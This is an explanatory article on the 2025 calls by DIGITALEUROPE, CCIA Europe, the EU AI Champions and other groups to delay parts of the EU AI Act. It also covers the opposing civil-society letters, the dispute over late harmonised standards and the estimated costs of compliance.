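# DIGITALEUROPE and the 2025 industry letters calling for a pause of the EU AI Act

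## The AI Act's deadlines and the associations that wanted them moved

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in 2024, but its duties start to apply in stages over three years. During 2025, trade associations and company executives asked the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, to delay some of those dates. They argued mainly that companies could not prepare for rules whose technical standards and guidance did not yet exist.

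Several coalitions made this request, on different terms. CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of an American technology association, called for a pause in its own name on 26 June 2025. A week later, the chief executives of 44 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels association with a much broader membership, signed neither document. In its June 2025 position paper, it asked for a delay tied to when standards became available, and it did not join a statement asking for postponement of the AI Act until March 2026.

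### The original timetable

Article 113 of the regulation sets the dates, and Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces the original wording. The Act was published on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on the twentieth day after that, 1 August, a date that also appears in an official European Union text amending the Act. The duties then followed in four steps.

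| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the ban on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on the bodies that assess products; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything else, including high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

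Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for a breach during the first year because Article 113 delayed Article 101, which gives it that power. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that a 2026 amendment moved the high-risk dates, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III.

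### General-purpose models and high-risk systems

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Practices at the unacceptable level, such as social scoring, have been illegal since February 2025. Most systems are in the lowest level and carry few or no duties. The 2025 dispute was mainly about the rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, which have a separate chapter outside the four levels.

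A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. Under the Act, the company that provides the model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

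An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of EU product law. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, and the Commission's examples include scoring exams, sorting CVs for recruitment and deciding who can obtain a loan. Annex I lists the existing product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

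Annex I has two sections. As adopted in 2024, Section A covered machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and several other product groups. The high-risk duties apply directly to AI in these products, on top of the product law. Section B covered cars, aircraft, trains, marine equipment and agricultural vehicles, among others. The duties affect AI in these products only indirectly, through the Commission, which has to take them into account when it writes new technical rules under each sector's own law. A maker of surgical robots therefore faced a fixed date in August 2027, but carmakers had no such date for the AI in their vehicles' safety systems.

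### Standards, and the documents that came late

The high-risk duties are broad. A provider must, for instance, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, a requirement too vague for an engineer to test a product against. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and their expert committees draft the text. A standard on accuracy might set out which error rates to measure, on what sort of data, and how to record the results. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching duty.

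Following a standard is voluntary. A company may show compliance another way, but it must then make the whole case itself and cannot be sure a regulator will accept it. Without a standard to follow, providers of certain biometric systems cannot assess their own systems and must go to an outside body. If standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission may adopt "common specifications", technical rules it writes itself that have the same legal effect. These also take time to write, so they were not an instant remedy in 2025.

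The Commission had originally asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but they were not ready. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, put the number of planned standards at about 35 and expected most of them only at the end of 2025 or in early 2026. It estimated that a company needs six to twelve months to implement a single standard. The Annex III duties were due on 2 August 2026. By that estimate, a company that received a standard at the end of December 2025 would finish between June and December 2026, and one that received it in March would finish in September at the earliest, after the deadline.

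The six-to-twelve-month estimate deserves some caution, though the standards are late whether or not it is accurate. The article draws on a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, which interviewed 23 AI providers, including Mistral. These companies stood to gain from more time, and the article itself recommends an extension of at least twelve months. It also reports that large multinationals, often from outside Europe, dominate the committees that write the standards, while small companies have little say. That complicates the industry's complaint somewhat, since large companies were prominent among those asking for a delay.

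Providers of general-purpose models were waiting instead for the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary code they can use to show that they meet their duties. InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*, which carries a Reuters report, notes that material on the GPAI rules due on 2 May 2025 was delayed. The Commission published the code on 10 July, which gave providers 23 days with the final text before their duties took effect, rather than the three months the Act had allowed for. Guidelines on who counts as a provider of such a model followed on 18 July.

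### Where "stop the clock" came from

"Stopping the clock" on a law means postponing the date when its duties begin to apply, usually to leave time for revising them. The phrase came into Brussels debates about the AI Act from a dispute over company reporting. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed its sustainability omnibus, a package to cut back two laws, one requiring companies to report on their environmental and social impact and the other requiring them to check their supply chains for abuses. The Commission put the delays in a short directive, which would postpone most of the reporting by two years and the first supply-chain duties by one. It put the substantive cuts, which were bound to take longer, in a separate proposal.

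The split worked as intended. Parliament approved the short directive on 3 April 2025 by 531 votes to 69, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, approved it on 14 April. The whole process took 47 days, while negotiators did not settle the substantive cuts until December. DIGITALEUROPE had itself lobbied on this package. Its *Memorandum* (2025), a budget paper for its members, reports that members of Parliament's legal affairs committee put forward 8 of the association's 13 amendments.

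The sustainability directive was not a close precedent for delaying the AI Act's first deadline. The dates in Article 113 are law, so the Commission cannot change them alone. It has to propose an amendment, which Parliament and the Council must adopt. When CCIA Europe made its call on 26 June, the GPAI duties were 37 days away. Even an amendment adopted with the unusual speed of the sustainability directive would have come too late, and Parliament does not normally vote in August. The high-risk duties were still more than a year off, which left time for an ordinary legislative amendment. In February, the Commission had also already drafted the substantive changes to the sustainability rules for which it wanted to stop the clock, whereas in June 2025 it had published no such revision of the AI Act.

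### DIGITALEUROPE

DIGITALEUROPE was formed in 1999 through the merger of two associations for the computing and telecoms industries, and took its current name in 2009. In February 2026 it reported that its members were 43 national associations and 120 companies, which together represent more than 56,000 businesses (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). Its web page *Our corporate members* gives a count of 134 companies.

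The February statement was a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and had portrayed DIGITALEUROPE as mainly a voice of Big Tech. DIGITALEUROPE answered that large technology companies are a small part of its membership, that each member has one vote, and that every company pays the same fee. Its accounts are consistent with the last claim. The 2025 memorandum forecast income of €9.24 million for that year, including €6.83 million from memberships, and valued two full memberships at €110,000, or about €55,000 each. At that price, 120 companies would pay €6.6 million, so companies rather than national associations seem to supply nearly all of the fee income.

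Equal votes and fees limit what any single member can impose. They matter less in the day-to-day drafting of positions, where a company with a large policy staff in Brussels probably has an advantage over one with none.

DIGITALEUROPE's members ranked the AI Act high among their priorities for 2026. "Digital Simplification Package (AI, Data & Cyber)" received 87 top-tier votes and "AI Act Implementation" 66, more than any other subject. The association also ties staff performance assessments to members' ratings of its policy impact. The same memorandum lists "delays granted for high-risk AI classification" among the industry's wins of 2025, although in December 2025 the Commission had only proposed that delay. The memorandum asked members to approve a larger budget, so DIGITALEUROPE had good reason to present its influence as strongly as possible.

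### CCIA Europe

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an older and more American body, says it was founded in 1972 and has its main office in Washington, with others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. The Brussels office, CCIA Europe, began with one person and had nine staff by 2024, according to CCIA's history of the office. Agence Europe's *AI Act* describes its members as large, mainly American digital companies and names Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

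The two associations' lobbying budgets are hard to compare. Lobbyists declare their annual spending in the EU Transparency Register, mostly in broad bands. LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, which copies register data, lists spending of between €400,000 and €499,999 for 2018, with four full-time lobbyists. That was before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the office has roughly doubled in size since. The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* places DIGITALEUROPE among the ten biggest spenders in the digital sector. The association's total forecast expenses for 2025, €9.47 million, are an upper limit on its lobbying spending that year, but they also cover events and externally funded projects.

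Register figures are unreliable. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German transparency group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, notes that registration is voluntary and that organisations declare their own figures. An earlier complaint by the two groups led to changes worth €47.7 million in the register, much of it from entries that had overstated their spending. The budgets that individual companies declare are large next to those of the associations. Meta declares at least €10 million a year, which is more than DIGITALEUROPE's entire income. Amazon declares €9 million and Apple €8 million.

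All three companies belong to both associations. So do Intel, Intuit, Red Hat and Samsung, according to membership lists from 2024 and 2025. Airbus, whose chief executive signed the July letter, was also on DIGITALEUROPE's list. So a company could press for a delay through several channels at once, and signing one document did not commit its associations to it.

### Which deadline mattered to whom

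Apart from the members they share, the associations have quite different memberships, and different parts of the AI Act affect them most. DIGITALEUROPE's 2024 list included Siemens, Bosch, Philips, Schneider Electric and BMW. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that its work on the AI rules centred on industries such as machinery, health technology, energy and cybersecurity. Medical device manufacturers already have to satisfy an outside assessor under the medical device law. The AI Act adds requirements to that process, and manufacturers have to know them before they fix a design, which can be years before the product reaches the market. In 2025 the standards were still unfinished, and the August 2027 deadline was already close for these companies.

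For developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the pressing date was 2 August 2025 and the missing document was the code of practice. The high-risk duties fall mostly on the businesses that turn those models into recruitment tools or medical products. CCIA's *AI Act* (2025), the press release of 26 June, fits this pattern. It called for the Act to be postponed until all the missing elements were in place, but it singled out only the rules for GPAI models and did not use the term "high-risk".

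The two interests could conflict. A manufacturer that builds someone else's model into a machine needs to know how the model works and where it fails, and the GPAI chapter requires the model's provider to supply that kind of information. Pausing the whole Act would have given the manufacturer more time but postponed its right to that information. Delaying only the high-risk duties would have avoided that problem but done little for the model's provider.

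## What the industry letters and statements asked for, and who signed them

None of the joint letters that DIGITALEUROPE signed in 2025 asked for a pause of the AI Act. In August, it joined chief executives in seeking a two-year postponement of a different law, the Data Act.

### DIGITALEUROPE's proposals for the AI Act

In mid-May 2025, DIGITALEUROPE and national technology associations met in Copenhagen and drew up requests for Denmark's upcoming presidency of the Council of the EU. DIGITALEUROPE's *Recommendations for the upcoming Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU* (2025) is mostly about investment, procurement and the single market, and has one bullet point on the AI Act. The associations wanted a narrower high-risk category, clearer duties, and implementation timed to the availability of harmonised standards, but did not say how long a delay should last.

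DIGITALEUROPE's position paper of 4 June, *Digital simplification package* (2025), was much more precise. It proposed that each high-risk requirement start to apply 12 months after publication of the harmonised standard that covers it. If a standard came out on 2 July 2026, for instance, the matching requirement would apply from 2 July 2027. Lawmakers would therefore not have to agree a new date each time a standard was late.

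The case for such a rule is fairly strong, since a company still has to adapt its systems and train its staff after a standard is published. DIGITALEUROPE cited internal estimates from the committee drafting the standards that the first might not be ready before mid-2026, and the full set not before December 2026, four months after the duties were due to start. The EU had already had this problem with medical devices. In April 2020 it postponed its new regulation on them by a year, only weeks before it was due to apply, and it has extended the deadlines several times since, partly because too few bodies were ready to assess the products. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to settle the terms of a delay in advance to avoid another series of last-minute postponements.

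However, the rule had no end date. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to delete the Commission's power to adopt common specifications, arguing that their mere possibility discourages companies from investing in harmonised standards. Without that fallback, a requirement would never apply if its standard never appeared. The paper also leaves open whether the 12 months would run from a standard's release by CEN and CENELEC or from its later citation in the Official Journal.

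For many manufacturers, the proposal on Annex I probably mattered more than the 12 months. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to merge the annex's two sections and treat every product in it as the Act treats cars and aircraft, so medical devices and machines would no longer face a fixed date in August 2027. Under its proposal, the rules later written for each sector could not go beyond the AI Act. Its best evidence came from medical devices, where the outside assessors, called notified bodies, were already under strain. According to figures it cited from TEAM-NB, an association of these assessors, only about 20 of 44 planned to seek authorisation under the AI Act, a shortage that finished standards would not have fixed.

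The paper did not ask for a general delay to the rules for GPAI models, but it did ask for an exemption for models already on the market before August 2025. These would have stayed out of scope until their providers changed them enough to count as distinct models, except that the duties on copyright and on summarising training content would still have applied from August 2027. The paper argued that companies might otherwise withdraw older models, and the products built on them, because compliance would cost more than the models were worth. It also expected many models to come into scope anyway as their providers updated them. But a provider that left a model largely unchanged could have avoided most of the duties indefinitely, so the exemption went well beyond a delay.

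Several other proposals would have removed duties permanently:

- **Registration.** Providers must enter Annex III systems in an EU database, even when they conclude that a particular system is not high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish the database, which it considered a burden and a security risk.
- **Fundamental-rights assessments.** Some organisations must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to rely on the assessments that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already requires. It acknowledged that these cover the processing of personal data, while the AI Act's version covers the whole system.
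- **Powers of the authorities.** DIGITALEUROPE wanted to end regulators' access to source code, and to stop national authorities from demanding extra measures for a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

Some of the paper's proposals would lighten supervision, but DIGITALEUROPE wanted to take the AI Office, which oversees GPAI models, out of the Commission and make it an independent body with supervisory powers across the EU. It also wanted an Industry Advisory Council that the office would have to consult.

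### The Data Act letter and the September declaration

The Data Act governs access to data from connected products, such as cars and industrial machines. New duties under it were due to start in September 2025. In early July, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, called a one-year delay "essential". In a letter on 4 August, DIGITALEUROPE and the heads of Siemens, SAP and other companies asked for a two-year delay, but for the AI Act they asked only for simplification.

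Timing may be part of the reason, since the Data Act's duties were weeks away and the AI Act's high-risk duties were a year off. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* reports that Siemens chief executive Roland Busch had refused to sign a letter seeking postponement of the AI Act because he felt it did not go far enough. He and the head of SAP wanted the law revised.

The August letter cited DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025), a summary of the association's demands on data, AI and cybersecurity. The brief repeats the main AI proposals of 4 June, including the 12-month rule, and contains a separate call to postpone the Data Act. A reader could therefore take the August letter for a request to delay both laws.

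The brief also gives the example of a European IT consultancy that built a tool to help a government agency screen job applicants more fairly. Recruitment tools are high-risk under the AI Act, so the firm had to test for bias, which in practice meant using data on ethnicity. DIGITALEUROPE reported that the GDPR required each candidate's explicit consent for this, and that the firm abandoned the project. But the association's own June paper describes an exception in the AI Act that allows providers to process such data to correct bias when this is "strictly necessary". DIGITALEUROPE wanted to change the test to "necessary". The uncertainty may well have been enough to deter a small firm, but it comes from the wording of the two laws, so a later start date would not have removed it.

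In another case, a large car manufacturer's platform let employees build their own AI tools and produced more than 300 app instances a week. The company feared that adding company data or adjusting prompts could legally make each one a new model, with the paperwork required of a model provider. DIGITALEUROPE again proposed a clearer definition.

The European AI & Tech Declaration followed on 9 September, the day before Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's State of the Union speech. DIGITALEUROPE's *Investing in Europe's AI & Critical Tech* (2025) announced it with 41 signatories, the heads of companies and trade associations. The text, DIGITALEUROPE's *The European CEO AI and critical tech declaration* (2025), mainly calls for investment and a unified European market. On regulation, the signatories asked the EU to reduce burdens and "meaningfully review our rules on AI, data and cyber".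 They did not ask for a pause or name the AI Act, although a footnote refers to the proposals in the executive brief.

By February 2026, the list had grown to 39 company heads, including those of Bosch, SAP, Nokia and Schneider Electric, and 32 representatives of national associations. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta were not on it. Two of the company heads, Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy and Roy Jakobs of Philips, had also signed the EU AI Champions letter in July 2025, which went further than DIGITALEUROPE's text by calling for a pause.

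### From complaints about the code to calls for a pause

In April 2025, fifteen associations, most of them national bodies, issued *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, a statement on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice. They told the Commission and the member states that the draft was still too burdensome and that companies needed to know their legal position when they modified someone else's model. They asked for a proportionate final code and did not seek a delay. The signatories included Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, but not DIGITALEUROPE or CCIA Europe. Eight of the fifteen later signed DIGITALEUROPE's Declaration, and the head of one, Estonia's ITL, was a vice-president of DIGITALEUROPE.

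Poland brought a "stop-the-clock" proposal to delay the AI Act to a meeting of EU ministers on 6 June, and Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce backed it the same day. On 26 June, CCIA Europe called on the EU's heads of state and government, who were meeting in Brussels, to instruct the Commission to change the timetable. It did not say how long the pause should last. It argued that a rushed start could put at risk the €3.4 trillion that the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030.

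An open-ended pause until the rules are complete leaves unclear what would count as complete. When the Commission published the final code on 10 July, CCIA objected to its provisions on outside evaluation of models and on copyright, among others, and said that companies still needed more time. CCIA was right that some documents were still missing, since the guidelines on who counts as a GPAI provider came out eight days later. But publishing every document would not have resolved its objections to the code's content.

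Smaller companies objected for somewhat different reasons. On 30 June, Sifted published a letter from close to 30 founders, executives and investors in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). The signatories included Anton Osika of the Swedish software company Lovable. Johannes Schildt, founder of the health company Kry, drafted the letter within days of Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, calling for the rules to be frozen. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's next company, told Sifted that bigger companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff and would probably be fine, while startups might leave Europe or lose investors. On this argument, unclear rules would strengthen the large companies that the Act is often thought to restrain.

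### The letter of 3 July and its signatories

The EU AI Champions Initiative is a coalition of European companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. Its letter went to von der Leyen and commissioners Henna Virkkunen, Stéphane Séjourné and Valdis Dombrovskis. The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" for both GPAI models and high-risk systems, according to the full text on the initiative's website. That would have delayed the GPAI duties until August 2027 and the duties for Annex III uses until August 2028.

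The signatories said a delay would give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules. The second reason is the better argument for a fixed pause, because a company that built its compliance system for 2026 might have to rebuild it after the rules were revised. The signatories accepted that AI needs regulation and said they had developed detailed proposals, but the letter includes none of them.

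Press reports gave different numbers of signatories. SiliconANGLE, relying on the Financial Times, reported 44 companies. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* gave 46, DIGIT gave 49 and Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) gave 50. An early list in RCR Wireless News' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* explains most of the difference, because its 50 names are 46 companies, three associations and the Initiative itself. So 46 is the number of companies, although heise online described its 46 as including associations. The figure of 49 is probably the full list without the Initiative, and 44 may come from a slightly earlier version.

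The list on the Initiative's website later grew to 58 names, made up of 52 companies, five associations and the Initiative. The eight additions include the aerospace and defence association ASD and the Dutch Startup Association. Some reports give a figure of 110, which is the size of the whole coalition, including many members that did not sign. DIGITALEUROPE, CCIA Europe and Siemens are on neither list. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) names Siemens as a signatory, but the company that signed was Siemens Energy, a separate business.

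### Two more requests in the autumn

On 16–17 October, the B9+ Group, a coalition of national business confederations from 12 member states, adopted a declaration in Lisbon for EU policymakers and the D9+, a forum of ministers from digitally advanced EU countries. B9+ Group's *Deliver EU digital competitiveness* (2025) proposes, as DIGITALEUROPE's June paper did, that high-risk requirements apply 12 months after the relevant standard is published. DIGITALEUROPE was not a signatory. The confederations also wanted the EU to concentrate on implementing the Act before considering new legislative changes, although the delay they proposed would itself require new legislation.

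The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, addressed its own letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, to von der Leyen and Virkkunen. The Alliance asked the Commission to delay the high-risk duties until August 2027 at the earliest, and in any case until six months after all the standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes were in place. Sandboxes let companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. By the Alliance's count, 15 of 45 standards had been published, one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, and eight had appointed the authorities to supervise the market.

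The published letter has no date or list of names, though the Alliance invited other organisations to sign. The Alliance's secretary general gave the same figures in an October article, *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* (Toffaletti, 2025). The letter also links to a report on the missing tools, probably the one MLex covered in late October in *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says*. The letter does not mention the delay that the Commission proposed on 19 November, so it most likely dates from between late October and then.

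Toffaletti argued that large model providers could cope with the uncertainty but small firms could not, and he proposed the six-month rule only for small and medium-sized companies. The letter asked for the delay to apply to everyone, which its main argument does not really require.

### How the requests compare

| Date (2025) | Signatories | Addressees | Law | Delay sought | Changes sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
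| April | 15 associations, mostly national | Commission, member states | AI Act (GPAI code) | None | Lighter code |
| 15–16 May | DIGITALEUROPE and national associations | Danish Council presidency | AI Act, among others | In step with standards; no set length | Narrower high-risk category |
| 4 June | DIGITALEUROPE | EU lawmakers | AI Act | High-risk: 12 months after each standard | Annex I products to Section B; exemption for existing models; fewer registrations and assessments |
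| 26 June | CCIA Europe | EU heads of state and government | AI Act | Until missing elements are in place | Simplification |
| 30 June | Close to 30 startup leaders and investors | EU | AI Act | Pause | Workable implementation plan |
| 3 July | EU AI Champions: 50 names, later 58 | Von der Leyen and three commissioners | AI Act | Two years, GPAI and high-risk | Simplification |
| 4 August | DIGITALEUROPE; heads of Siemens, SAP and others | Commission | Data Act and AI Act | Two years, Data Act only | Simplification of the AI Act |
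| 9 September | 41 heads of companies and associations | EU policymakers | AI, data and cyber rules | None | Review of the rules |
| 16–17 October | B9+ Group | D9+ ministers, EU policymakers | AI Act, among others | High-risk: 12 months after each standard | Less registration |
| Probably late October to mid-November | European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Von der Leyen, Virkkunen | AI Act | High-risk: August 2027 at the earliest, and six months after all tools are ready | None |

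If the standards had arrived when DIGITALEUROPE's June paper estimated, the first in mid-2026 and the last in December, the requirements for Annex III uses would have taken effect one by one between mid-2027 and December 2027 under DIGITALEUROPE's formula. The Alliance's six months would have run out in June 2027, so the requirements would have applied from its minimum date of August 2027, provided that the sandboxes and guidance were ready too. Both dates are earlier than August 2028, when the two-year pause in the EU AI Champions letter would have ended. But that pause would have ended whether or not the standards were finished, whereas the other two delays could have continued for as long as the standards were late.

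DIGITALEUROPE supported the delay after the Commission proposed it. On 19 November, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) said the extra time was necessary to finish the standards, and asked for further changes for products such as medical devices and machinery that already have their own safety laws. In March 2026 it joined ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, which asked for a separate law to postpone the deadlines. *45 Industry Associations Sign a Joint Statement to boost Europe's AI Competitiveness* (2026), which announced the statement, called it the "first joint industry statement" on the AI package.

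## Why civil-society groups opposed a delay, and where the two sides disagreed

On 9 July 2025, six days after the EU AI Champions letter, a coalition of digital-rights, consumer and human-rights groups asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the AI Act. The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, went to Virkkunen, Séjourné and Dombrovskis, three of the four recipients of the company heads' letter. The other signatories included the European consumer organisation BEUC, Access Now, Amnesty International and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe).

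Forty-three organisations and nine individuals signed the text, but published counts differ on whether to include the individuals. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), which announced the text, gives the full total of 52 experts, academics and organisations. Stieffatre's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, written for the news agency Agence Europe, counts only the 43 associations.

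The civil-society signatories were responding to governments as well as companies. They cited Council meetings on 6 and 24 June and Poland's proposal to stop the clock. They also criticised calls for a pause from "parts of industry", but did not mention DIGITALEUROPE. In *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, Kroet (2025) linked the civil-society letter to the one from the company heads.

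### The case against a delay

The signatories' best argument was the precedent of the sustainability omnibus. They believed that package had gone far beyond its original aims and greatly weakened the laws it was meant to simplify. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, had opened an inquiry into how the Commission prepared it. The signatories feared the same would happen to the AI Act, so they opposed even "targeted changes". Their fear was reasonable, because the company heads had asked for a pause partly to give the EU time to simplify the rules.

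They also argued that reopening the Act would undermine legal certainty. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), the German study of 23 AI providers, found that some growing startups had been preparing for the standards since mid-2023. A delay would reduce the value of that work. But younger startups in the same study could not plan because they had no clear guidance, so a fixed date gave them little certainty.

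The civil-society signatories saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. They wanted the Commission to enforce the Act in full, and to carry out an impact assessment and a public consultation before proposing any change. They too complained about late implementation, because the Commission had not yet set up the Advisory Forum, which gives civil society a formal role under the Act. They wanted the Commission to catch up, whereas the companies wanted the deadlines moved.

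### The response to the Commission's proposal

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025. In 2026, as Parliament and the Council prepared for final negotiations, 40 organisations used Amnesty International's *Open Letter* to ask them to reject the proposal altogether. About half of the 40 had also signed in July 2025, but BEUC and CDT Europe were not among them.

The civil-society groups objected partly to the procedure, because the Commission had produced no impact assessment. Most of their other objections concerned permanent changes to the Act, which the July signatories had feared. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register Annex III systems that they consider not to be high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for this in June 2025, when it proposed abolishing the whole database. Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty, but providers would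 no longer have to enter certain details, such as their reasons for exempting a system.

The 40 organisations also objected that bodies protecting fundamental rights would lose some of their power to request documents directly from companies and public institutions. Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, had published a joint statement on the proposals in March.

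Parliament's changes to Annex I would have required thirteen delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it. The organisations argued that this would complicate the Act and weaken protection for patients. DIGITALEUROPE had presented regulating Annex I products under their own sectors' laws as a simplification. It may well be simpler for a manufacturer with one product, but anyone following the rules across many sectors would have more texts to read.

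### Why the standards were late

The July signatories held industry mainly responsible for the delay in the standards, so they thought it "especially regrettable" that companies cited missing standards as a reason for a pause. They gave no source for that charge, though shortly before it they cited Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) on industry's influence over JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts the AI standards.

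CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and identified 143 members. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. At least two members also worked for DIGITALEUROPE.

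The European Commission has given two different accounts of the balance between industry and other groups in JTC 21. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. Later, in reply to an Ombudsman's inquiry that followed a complaint by CEO, the Commission cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025. By that count, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21.

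Neither count is very reliable. A LinkedIn search could miss people who do not mention their committee work, and a questionnaire's results depend on who answers it. The committee's internal list cannot confirm either count, because it shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

Headcounts are also a poor guide to influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. But Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

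The best evidence that companies caused delay is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to an expert on the committee, large American technology companies pushed to make it the standard for the AI Act's quality management duty. Others objected that it covers an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable, partly because it addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

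Kilian and colleagues give 29 July 2026 as the forecast date for the vote on the European standard for quality management, four days before the Annex III duties were due to start. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were deliberately slowing the standards work, but this is unproven.

DIGITALEUROPE had a different explanation. It argued that the Act reflects European priorities, so the committee could not simply reuse international standards and often had to start from scratch. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 supports this, but it also suggests that the companies promoting the standard took up the committee's time with a shortcut that was never likely to work.

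The Commission's timetable was also tight. It requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and allowed about 23 months. Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months for European standards, which would have meant finishing in October 2025. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

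So companies probably caused some of the delay, but the evidence does not show that they caused most of it. The companies that suffered were also not necessarily the ones on the committee. Few of the 23 providers in the German study took an active part in standard-setting, and several thought the process favoured larger corporations.

Industry's influence is a more serious problem for DIGITALEUROPE's proposal that each duty start 12 months after its standard, because the committee's pace would have determined when the law applied. Companies with experts on the committee would have had less reason to hurry, and a dispute like the one over ISO/IEC 42001 would have delayed the duty itself by a year.

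### Complying without standards

DIGITALEUROPE accepts that companies can comply without standards. In a footnote to its June paper, it says that other methods can be more burdensome than the Commission's common specifications, which it wanted to abolish in the same paper. Without the 12-month rule, abolishing the specifications would have left companies with only the more burdensome methods whenever a standard was late.

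Kilian and colleagues describe the alternative as a long legal memorandum backed by technical experts' opinions. The companies they interviewed were often unsure what evidence would be enough, particularly on bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods of checking its performance would be acceptable. Companies already regulated under medical device law were more confident of meeting the deadline.

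Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the Act lets companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, so most providers would not need approval in advance. A company could therefore sell a CV-sorting tool without a standard or an outside certificate, but it would risk a regulator later disagreeing with its assessment. A large company can probably manage that risk, but a startup with a dozen employees may not be able to.

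Common specifications would have reduced the risk for both. The Commission could adopt them only if CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline and no harmonised standard was likely to arrive sooner. The Commission had moved that deadline from April to August 2025. After August, it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but was not planning common specifications. It was considering guidance instead, which might help companies understand their duties but would not give them a legal presumption of compliance.

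The July signatories asked for full enforcement without explaining how a small company should prove compliance in the meantime. This was a real difficulty for companies, though a delay was not the only possible remedy.

### What compliance costs

The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* of March 2026, which DIGITALEUROPE signed, puts the initial cost for a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system at up to €319,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. It also gives a higher initial figure of €600,000, which it says would reduce profits by 30–40%.

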